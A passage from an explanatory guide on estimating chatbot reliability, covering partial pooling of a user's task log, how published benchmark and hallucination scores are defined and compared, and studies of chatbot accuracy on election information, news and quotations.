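| None yet | – | 85% |
| 1 right in 3 | 33% | 73% |
| 3 right in 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 20 right in 40 | 50% | 57% |
| 38 right in 40 | 95% | 93% |

A model that is usually right will sometimes succeed only once in its first three attempts, so that result lowers the estimate only to 73%. Twenty successes in forty are much harder to explain by bad luck, so they lower the estimate to 57%, even though the success rate is higher. A user who judged each task entirely separately would rank the two tasks in the opposite order and might abandon the more promising one.

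The right value of *m* depends on how jagged the model is. If reliability varies little between kinds of task, the overall mean is a good guide to each of them and *m* should be large. If it varies a lot, *m* should be small. For the beta distribution, the standard deviation between kinds is the square root of

mean × (1 − mean)/(*m* + 1).

With a mean of 85%, setting *m* to 10 means assuming that kinds of task typically differ from the mean by about 11 percentage points.

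| Typical difference between kinds | *m* | Estimate after 1 right in 3 | Estimate after 20 right in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 | 82% | 69% |
| 11 points | 10 | 73% | 57% |
| 21 points | 2 | 54% | 52% |

The student can roughly estimate the spread from the kinds of task she has checked most. The spread will look somewhat larger than it is, because even with 40 results per kind, chance alone would make the observed shares differ by 5 or 6 points.

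The student should calculate the overall mean by averaging the means for each kind of task, not by averaging every answer in the log. If four fifths of her entries were scripts, the average over all answers would mostly describe scripts. The mean may still be too high for a new task, because people tend to use a chatbot where they expect it to work. It is also better to average over similar tasks. If she wants a script that converts her coordinates, the average over her other coding tasks is a better starting point than one that includes letters and literature searches.

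Partial pooling assumes that reliability varies smoothly around the mean. It would have worked badly for Bhatia's puzzle-solving model, which failed on the easiest boards. When a user has a definite reason to think that a model either can or can't do a task, she should judge from a couple of trials, as with the misread dates.

### Distrust that spreads to other systems

People also carry judgements from one system to another. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people use several algorithms for different prediction tasks. Biswas and colleagues report that, in this study, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

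People generalise from a single failure more with machines than with other people. *Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on failures of AI in government. Participants expected failure more from a second algorithm than from a second person after learning that the first had failed. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four further experiments and linked it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

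A good record may count for less when it belongs to an AI than when it belongs to a human. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures and said that they came from an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought the sequences came from a human.

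Experience with one language model is some guide to another, because different companies train their models on similar text and by similar methods. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If one chatbot invents a finding for an obscure paper, the student should be more suspicious of what another chatbot says about that paper, and perhaps about obscure papers in general. The invented finding gives her no such reason to doubt the algorithm that forecasts the tides at her marsh. Once she has checked a few of the second chatbot's results, they should outweigh what she learned from the first.

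### Deciding whether two tasks are of one kind

All these calculations depend on how a user groups her tasks. Groups that are too broad hide differences she needs to know about, while groups that are too narrow contain only two or three results each. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) offers two measures of whether a group is useful for warning people. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

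The student's early log had 2 errors in 20 scripts and 6 in 15 title-only summaries. The title-only summaries account for 6 of the 8 errors, a coverage of 75%, and their error ratio is 0.67 (6 errors to 9 correct answers). The scripts have a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of 0.11. A warning about title-only summaries would help her avoid most of the errors with little downside, while a warning about scripts would mostly discourage her from using good answers.

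Even when a model makes many errors on one kind of task, most of its errors may be on other kinds. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the 49 curriculum standards they tested, and looked for standards with an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five, which contained 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11%, so a user who learned to avoid it would still have met about 89% of the model's errors. Both counts exclude a standard with no right answers. Grouping the problems in another way might have captured more of the errors.

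Users must also be able to tell which group a request belongs to before they see the answer. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts. It fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit those questions. The study was small and had no untaught comparison group, so practice on the same questions may account for some of the improvement.

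It therefore helps to group tasks by what the user can see in her own request. The information supplied in the request is often a better guide than the topic. Summarising a pasted paper on wading birds is probably more like summarising a pasted paper on soil than like recalling a bird paper from its title. The user can also see whether the task needs exact calculation, how long it is and how unusual the material is.

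For a judgement to carry over, the conditions also have to be similar. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes research on programs that diagnose illness from chest X-rays, not on language models. Some of the best programs at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, although the task was nominally the same and the average at the second hospital looked good. If the student moves to a project with differently formatted data, she should again check a few scripts before adding them to her old record.

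Once both groups have some results, she can check whether chance could explain the difference between them. If she wrote the 35 results from her early log on cards, shuffled them and dealt out 20, those 20 would contain two errors or fewer only about 5% of the time. This is fair evidence for judging scripts and title-only summaries separately, which she already had a plausible reason to do. With only five results of each, she could learn very little from this test, and it would be better to keep the two groups and pool them partially.

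A stricter test is to predict results she hasn't seen yet. If she thinks converting coordinates belongs with her other coding tasks, where the chatbot is right about 90% of the time, she should expect about nine of the next ten conversions to be right. If only five are, that is good evidence that she has grouped them wrongly. New results are especially important when the idea for a group came from the errors themselves. Anyone who looks through a log for long enough will find that the mistakes cluster on Thursdays, or in questions about birds, and most such clusters will disappear over the following month.

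## Building a balanced body of evidence and reading published scores

The ecology student's log covers one chatbot and a handful of tasks. For anything else she depends on other people's evidence, and most of what reaches her will be about striking successes or serious failures, because hardly anyone posts about routine work such as a correctly tidied table. Even a very good model will produce many failures. If 10,000 people each ask it 100 questions and it gets 99% of them right, it will still give 10,000 wrong answers.

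Companies select successes instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists achievements including three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch and two open problems in black-hole physics that they solved. One such success is enough to show that a model can do something. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the models made, so readers can't tell from the list how likely they are to succeed at the next device or problem. Similarly, the student's invented bird finding shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

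### What makes evidence balanced

A balanced body of evidence shows successes and failures in the proportion in which they occur. For a model that is right 95% of the time, that means 19 successes for every failure, so a file with ten of each would be badly slanted. To avoid slanting the file, the collector needs to choose tasks by a rule, such as every third request or the first one each morning, fix that rule before seeing any results, and count every outcome. The collector also needs to grade errors by severity, so that a misspelt author's name does not count the same as a wrong drug dose.

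A reader also needs to know the model, its version, its settings and the date. Settings can matter more than the choice of model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The model scored 63% with the test's standard harness, the set of tools a model can use while it works, and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one.

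Even under the same full name, a model may perform differently from one service to another. Anyone can download some models and run them as a paid service, and the companies that do so sometimes store the model's numbers less precisely or cap the length of its answers to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 of these services with the firm's own copies of the same models, and 24 scored lower by more than the margin of error. With so many comparisons, a few of the 24 may have scored lower by chance, but when one of these models disappoints a user, the provider may be the cause.

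An error rate means little without a baseline. The student is choosing between the chatbot and whatever she would use otherwise, such as a colleague, a search engine or her own memory, and these make mistakes too. Finally, the evidence should come from several groups that each chose their own questions and graded the answers separately. Ten articles about the same study count as only one piece of evidence. Hardly any published result meets all these conditions, but a result that misses one can still be useful if the reader knows which one it misses.

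### A grid of tasks and conditions

A simple way to organise the evidence is a grid, with kinds of task down the side and conditions across the top. The student's grid might look like this.

| Kind of task | Request alone, one try | With search or the material pasted in, one try | With the material, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault in a script | Not tried | 18 of 20 right | Not tried |
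| Reporting a paper's findings | 9 of 15 right | 1 answer, unchecked | Not tried |
| Choosing a statistical test | 17 of 20 right | Not tried | Not tried |
| Converting coordinates | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

Most of the grid will stay empty. Four kinds of task and three yes-or-no conditions (search, several tries, an expert user) make 32 cells, and 20 results in each would take 640 checked answers. She should start with one cell per task, the one that matches how she works. For the task that matters most to her, she can then change one condition at a time, which adds three cells. That makes 7 cells and 140 answers, which is still a lot but possible over a year.

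The conditions belong in their own columns because they can change the result a good deal. In its FACTS tests of factual accuracy, Google DeepMind (2025) scores answers from memory separately from answers found by searching. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 35% when answering from memory and by 55% when using search, so someone who never turns search on would have seen much less of the improvement.

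Several tries can make a mediocre model look superb. If a model is right 60% of the time and its tries are independent, at least one of five will be right 99% of the time. For a script this is a real gain, because the student can run all five versions and keep the one that works. For a paper's findings it is no use, since she would have five summaries and no idea which to believe. (Tries are rarely independent, so the real figure would be lower than 99%.)

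Results also depend on the user's expertise. The student knows to mention that her plots are nested within marshes. A volunteer who helps with the bird counts might leave that out, get worse advice from the same model, and be less likely to notice. Specialists' results may therefore overstate how well the model works for everyone else.

A user's record of a model's results should give the reason for each gap: she hasn't tried the task, she tried it but couldn't settle who was right, or her only result is from last year's version. She can fill a gap with a pooled estimate from similar tasks or with a published figure, but she should label it as such, or in six months she may mistake it for something she counted herself.

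### Reading one score closely

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a good test to learn on because it separates wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, without search or other tools.

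In the original design, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in these groups, the three published measures are

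accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of replies that are not correct, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

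A "hallucination rate of 57%" means that when the model fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 43%. It doesn't mean that the model invents more than half of what it tells people. Someone who has an answer from the model needs to know how often its answers are wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, that is about 12 in every 91, or 13%.

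The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. If it then learns to correctly answer 25 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 5. Its rate rises to 20/25, or 80%, although it makes no more errors than before.

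A very low rate doesn't guarantee quality either. The third-lowest on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably achieves this mostly by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the net score. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025.

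That ranking also shows why scores should be dated. The best net score in that first test was 4.8. A year later it is 67, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) had by then removed the questions that had become too easy. Anyone who decided in 2025 that models are as likely to be wrong as right on hard facts had good evidence at the time, but now has reason to check again.

Several features of the test make the 12% a limited guide for an ordinary user. The question writers aimed for facts that only an expert would know, so most people's questions should produce fewer errors. The student's questions, which are about wading birds in particular marshes, might produce more. Chatbots can also often search the web, which the test forbids. The effort setting matters less. The figures are for the model at maximum effort, but two settings lower it still gets 77% right, with a net score of 64.

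Two other worries are minor. With 3,000 questions, the chance involved in choosing them gives the 79% a margin of error of only about 1.5 points either way. Models might also have seen the published questions during training, but across 86 models, average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

### Which model suits which user

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaves quite differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 58%, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% on the same version of the test. The table gives the remaining figures.

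| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 54 | 11% |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Fable answers far more questions correctly, but Carbon gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. When Carbon answers, it is wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 13% for Fable.

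The net score ranks Fable higher, but it counts one wrong answer as doing as much harm as one right answer does good. A user can choose her own weighting instead. If a wrong answer does her *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, and an abstention does neither, Fable's score is 79 − 12*L* and Carbon's is 58 − 4.5*L*. The two scores are equal when *L* is 21/7.5, or 2.8.

If the student wants the names of statistical methods that she will look up before using, Fable is the better choice, because a wrong name wastes only a few minutes. If she is filling in the legal protection status of 200 species and won't check each one, a wrong entry could easily do more than three times as much harm as a right one does good, so she should prefer Carbon and look up the blanks herself. (In late October Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, so she may have to apply the same reasoning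 to another cautious model.) Someone for whom blanks are a serious problem, perhaps because there is no other source to consult, has more reason to choose Fable.

Two models can have nearly the same net score but very different rates of right and wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Google's Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. Argon got 50% right and about 8% wrong, while Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong. A user who saw only the net scores would think the choice hardly mattered.

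### One model, three hallucination rates

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a results table that included a hallucination rate from an internal test. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rate was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. and 2% by 5:20 p.m., after the page had become widely viewable. A day later it was 4.2% again. The rate for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

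OpenAI told Forlini that most such results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, tools and test run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate for the model people could use. That may be true, but an outsider can't check whether ordinary variation explains the change. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that OpenAI's technical document on the model omits even the number of questions in the test. If there were 200 questions, a drop from 4.2% to 2% would mean going from about eight errors to four, which could easily be chance. If there were 5,000, it would mean going from 210 errors to 100, which is very unlikely to be chance.

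Some of the revisions to other results favoured OpenAI's rivals, so the episode is weak evidence of deliberate flattery. It is more useful as a guide to using such figures. Astra had a much lower rate than its predecessor in every copy, so that comparison still holds, but a claim such as "Astra hallucinates once in fifty answers" is not reliable.

Artificial Analysis puts Astra's hallucination rate at 50%. The gap between 50% and 4.2% exists partly because AA-Omniscience leaves correct answers out of the denominator. But Astra answered about 19% of all questions wrong on the older version of the test, so the questions or the definition of a hallucination must differ too. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing what OpenAI asked and how it graded the replies.

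Changing a benchmark's questions can by itself change a model's score substantially. Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the older version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on the current one a month later. In between, Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions and those it had made public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Someone who compared the two figures without reading the notes would probably think Google had improved the model.

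### Chatbots and voters

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested how chatbots answer voters' questions and published very different error rates. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of eight outlets' coverage, lists figures from 5.1% to almost 40%.

Much of the spread appears within a single project. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents results from a test of seven chatbots and search tools commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. Their October results include four error rates.

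| Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| How to vote | A stated fact was outdated or wrong | 13.9% |
| How to vote | Could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step | 5.9% |

All four can be correct, and a headline writer can choose among them. The last row is the most useful to a voter because it counts only the errors that could do harm.

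The products also differed widely, so the 13.9% average is a poor guide to any of them. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of replies to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner names the products but not the model versions, so a reader can't tell whether the Claude tested here is related to the one that leads AA-Omniscience. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR's story about this study and NPR's own test included objections from OpenAI and Anthropic to parts of the findings.

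Coverage of a separate *Washington Post* test shows how abstentions can be reported as errors. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) has "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under its headline. In the article itself, 48% is how often chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address, and those that did find one were wrong 22% of the time. On that account, chatbots named the wrong district in 0.52 × 0.22, or about 11%, of cases. Getting no district is annoying because the voter has to look elsewhere, but a wrong district could give her the wrong list of candidates.

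In these tests, Gardner also does not compare the chatbots with a baseline such as an ordinary web search or a call to an election office, so the results can't show whether voters who used chatbots ended up worse informed. But the practical decision is the same whichever figure is best, because even 5.9% is too high for a registration deadline that anyone can look up on an official website in a minute.

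### Reporting your own experience

The same standards apply when someone tells colleagues about a chatbot. After her good Monday, the student might have written, "This thing is a genius. It found in a minute a bug I'd been hunting for two days." A term later, with her log open, she could write this instead.

> Between September and November I gave the chatbot 20 scripts I couldn't fix, using the September version on its default setting and pasting in any error message. It found the fault in 18, including one I had spent two days on. The other two times it sent me looking in the wrong place for about an hour. I checked each fix by counting the sites in the output. I didn't ask a colleague about the same scripts, so I don't know whether a colleague would have done better.

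After Friday she might have written: "It makes up research. Keep it away from your thesis." The fair version is again longer and duller.

> Over the same months I asked the same version what 15 papers had found, giving only their titles, with search off. I checked its answers against all 15 papers. It had invented findings for six and stated them all without hedging. One of those findings would have gone into my thesis if I hadn't already known the paper. I've barely tried pasting in the full text, so I can't say how much that helps.

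One person could post both reports about the same chatbot on the same day without contradicting herself. A colleague could add the counts from both to her own grid, but from the original versions she could learn only how the writer felt.

Most real reports are useful but incomplete. Lefkowitz complains that when chatbots are asked for a list of references with a source for each, they stop giving the sources halfway through. This warning is useful because it describes a specific fault and where in the answer to look for it. But without the model's name or the number of lists, readers can't tell how often to expect the fault.

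Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, enthusiastically recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but adds that it will not be appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. The recommendation specifies the kind of task and a model for comparison, but includes no counts.

Few people keep a log, but a report from memory is better than none. Such a report is more useful if the writer gives a rough number of attempts and says so when one striking case prompted it.

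### "Can make mistakes"

Chatbot companies publish their own judgement of the chatbot's reliability under every conversation. Lefkowitz quotes three of these notices. Google's is "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", Anthropic's is nearly the same, and OpenAI's is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

The notices are almost useless as evidence about reliability, because they give no error rate and appear under right and wrong answers alike. By Stringham and colleagues' proposed measures for warnings, a notice under every answer in the student's early log would cover all 8 errors but have an error ratio of only 0.30. A warning limited to title-only summaries would have more than twice that ratio and still cover most of the errors.

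The notices have some value for newcomers, who may not know that a fluent, detailed answer can be entirely made up. After that, users learn nothing more from them. Regular users probably stop paying attention to the notices, since most of the answers above them are fine.

OpenAI's wording is the best of the three. Users often know which information is important, though Lefkowitz mocks the wording for leaving them to work that out. A voter, for example, knows that a registration deadline matters more to her than a candidate's age. But she can't know which answers are doubtful, and none of the notices help with that. Google and Anthropic ask her to double-check everything, which almost nobody will do because it would use up most of the time the chatbot saves.

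A company could write a better notice using information it already has or could easily collect. For example, it could state under an answer about voting how often its answers on that subject were wrong in the last month's tests, and link to the state's election office. Such notices would go out of date and would need a test for each subject, so they are realistic only for a few subjects where errors are common or do serious harm. A draft letter to a landowner would need no notice.

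## What the evidence shows for each kind of task

The ecology student can fill some of the gaps in her grid with published results, as long as she knows what each test counted as a failure and how easily a user would notice one. A model that gets one answer in ten wrong does little damage if the wrong answers are obvious, but a good deal if they look like the correct ones.

### Easy questions asked many times

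Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, tests whether models get easy questions right every time. One of its 544 prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task.

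*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and scored them in three ways. The ordinary score is the share of single answers that are right. The lenient score gives credit for at least one success in four tries. The strict score gives credit for a family of four versions of a question only if the model answers every version correctly on all four tries, for 16 right answers in total. The top five models got 96% to 98% on the ordinary score and 100% of families on the lenient one. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, and the best got 92.4%. One weaker model got only 18.6% on the strict score, although it solved nearly every family on the lenient one.

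Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so small differences in rank mean little. Rojas also writes that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong, which overstates the problem. The model gave at least one wrong answer out of 16 on one family in thirteen, but far fewer than one in thirteen of its answers were wrong.

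The scores also show that the errors bunch together. If they fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, but the top five averaged 85.8%. If the best model was right on 98% of single tries, all its wrong answers would fall in 7.6% of the families, where it would be wrong about a quarter of the time. This is fairly good news for someone with a routine task, because either the model handles the task steadily or checking ten results would expose the problem about 95% of the time.

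These error rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that only 3 of the 136 question families test general arithmetic, while 79 include a picture. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, most often a misjudged position, direction or path (31%) or a miscount of objects (23%). Only 58% of the prompts have pictures, so the models went wrong on those at least about twice as often as on text-only prompts. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

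A user can catch nearly all of these errors by looking at the picture, but she is less likely to look if she is using the chatbot to avoid counting the birds in 400 photographs herself.

### News

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took the latest articles from six regional BBC News services, including Hindi and Arabic, and had a model turn them into 150 questions, each with five possible answers. The questions were about details such as a date, a figure or the host city of peace talks. The chatbots could search the web. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini.

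These scores depend on the chatbot being given answer options. The researchers also asked one day's questions without options, and accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average. Blind guessing can't account for much of this drop, because a chatbot that knows 94% of the answers and guesses the rest from five options would score about 95%, only one point more. The options must help in some other way, perhaps by showing the chatbot what sort of detail to look for.

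Most of the errors came from the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, breaks down all 1,497 wrong answers. In 39% the chatbot did not find relevant material, and in 33% it answered from a different source on the same topic. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. A reader would have trouble noticing this kind of error, because the answer gives little or no sign that a different source was used. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other services.

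Small mistakes in the question reduced accuracy far more. The researchers altered one detail in questions about American and Canadian news, as a user might by misremembering who said something. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Chatbots sometimes spotted the mistake and still answered wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and still scored highest, because its search often turned up the true facts anyway. A user would struggle to notice a wrong answer of this kind, since it starts from her own mistake.

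People also ask chatbots to explain the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested how well they do this. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The 30 main questions came from real audiences. The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sources and context, opinion presented as fact, and slant that the chatbot had added.

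In the study, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had problems with accuracy. Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly missing or wrong sources, compared with about 34% for the other three products. Accuracy problems were similarly common in all four products, affecting between 18% and 22% of answers.

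Some of the errors were easy to notice. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. An error about bird flu was harder to notice. Asked whether to worry about the disease, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. A reader would have had to open the link to see the article's date, and Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The chatbots also refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set.

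The BBC had run a smaller first round in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions and found significant problems in 51% of them. In the second round, the figure for the BBC's own answers was 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, this drop is unlikely to be chance. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some products between rounds, which may have hidden some progress.

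The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The 45% figure also describes the free chatbots of early summer 2025, which are now well out of date. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

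Tests rarely compare chatbots with the alternative, but one that did so for news favoured the chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who gave up chatbots for a search engine because of the 45% might have been worse informed on this kind of question.

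### Public information

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark started by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Over ten weeks, the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, and its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The graders judged whether answers were accurate, transparent about their sources and limits, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on civic matters.

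The chatbots were reliably accurate on many questions, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. When they made errors, they typically presented an old rule or figure as current, or gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers also contradicted each other over time.

Asking every day is a good way to catch that last fault, which a single round of questions would have missed. It adds much less to what we know about accuracy in general, because there are only 22 underlying questions. Even a chatbot that answered all of them correctly every day could get up to about 13% of similar questions wrong. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often to expect them.

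A resident of Scotland who reads a confident account of the English rule has no reason to doubt it unless she already knows that the Scottish rule is different. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found a similar risk when it tested models on questions about British government services. Every model's answers varied a great deal, with a "long tail" of bad ones, so even a model with a good average could have given someone a bad answer about capital gains tax. Giving the models examples of good answers made their replies shorter and less accurate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that, according to the same research, people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system knows better than they do.

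Chatbots do worse on new falsehoods. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and more than one repeated misinformation, sometimes even after the charity had published a correction. NPR's more favourable result concerned false stories that NewsGuard had already identified. A user can reasonably expect better answers about a year-old rumour than about one from this morning.

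Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers 12,542 answers from four popular chatbots, reports the highest error rate. Experts found a material flaw in 90% of the answers about the American midterm elections. This is compatible with the 5.1% rate of clear factual errors that Gardner reported for voters' questions, because Forum AI also counts a partisan lean or a link to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw. A voter can mostly ignore the 90% when asking when registration closes, but should take it more seriously when asking which party has the better economic record. Even then, the figure combines three kinds of flaw, so the voter can't use it to work out which kind to look out for.

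### Quoting and citing documents

The invented bird finding in the student's case was a failure to report a source accurately, and the broadcasters' study has the most direct evidence on this kind of failure. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. The share was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted the least.

Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations. Two appeared in none of the sources it cited. The third kept the meaning of what the head of a trade union had said but changed her words from "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", as the BBC reported them, to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". This sort of error is nearly impossible to notice from the answer, because quotation marks and a link make a sentence look checked and the altered version reads as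 naturally as the original.

Suzgun and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always took the right answer from it. The two findings are compatible, because picking one figure out of an article is easier than writing several paragraphs about it with accurate quotations. The chatbots in the later study were also newer and had options to choose from.

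This is a reason for the student to paste in the full text of a paper when she wants one particular result, because the model then doesn't have to search, and most of the news errors arose in the search. It is a weaker reason to trust a long summary, and weaker still to quote from one. Medical references need particular care, since Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 30% to 50% of statements in medical answers may lack adequate support in the sources given for them. An unsupported statement can still be true, but a reader can't use the reference to check it.

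### Law and medicine

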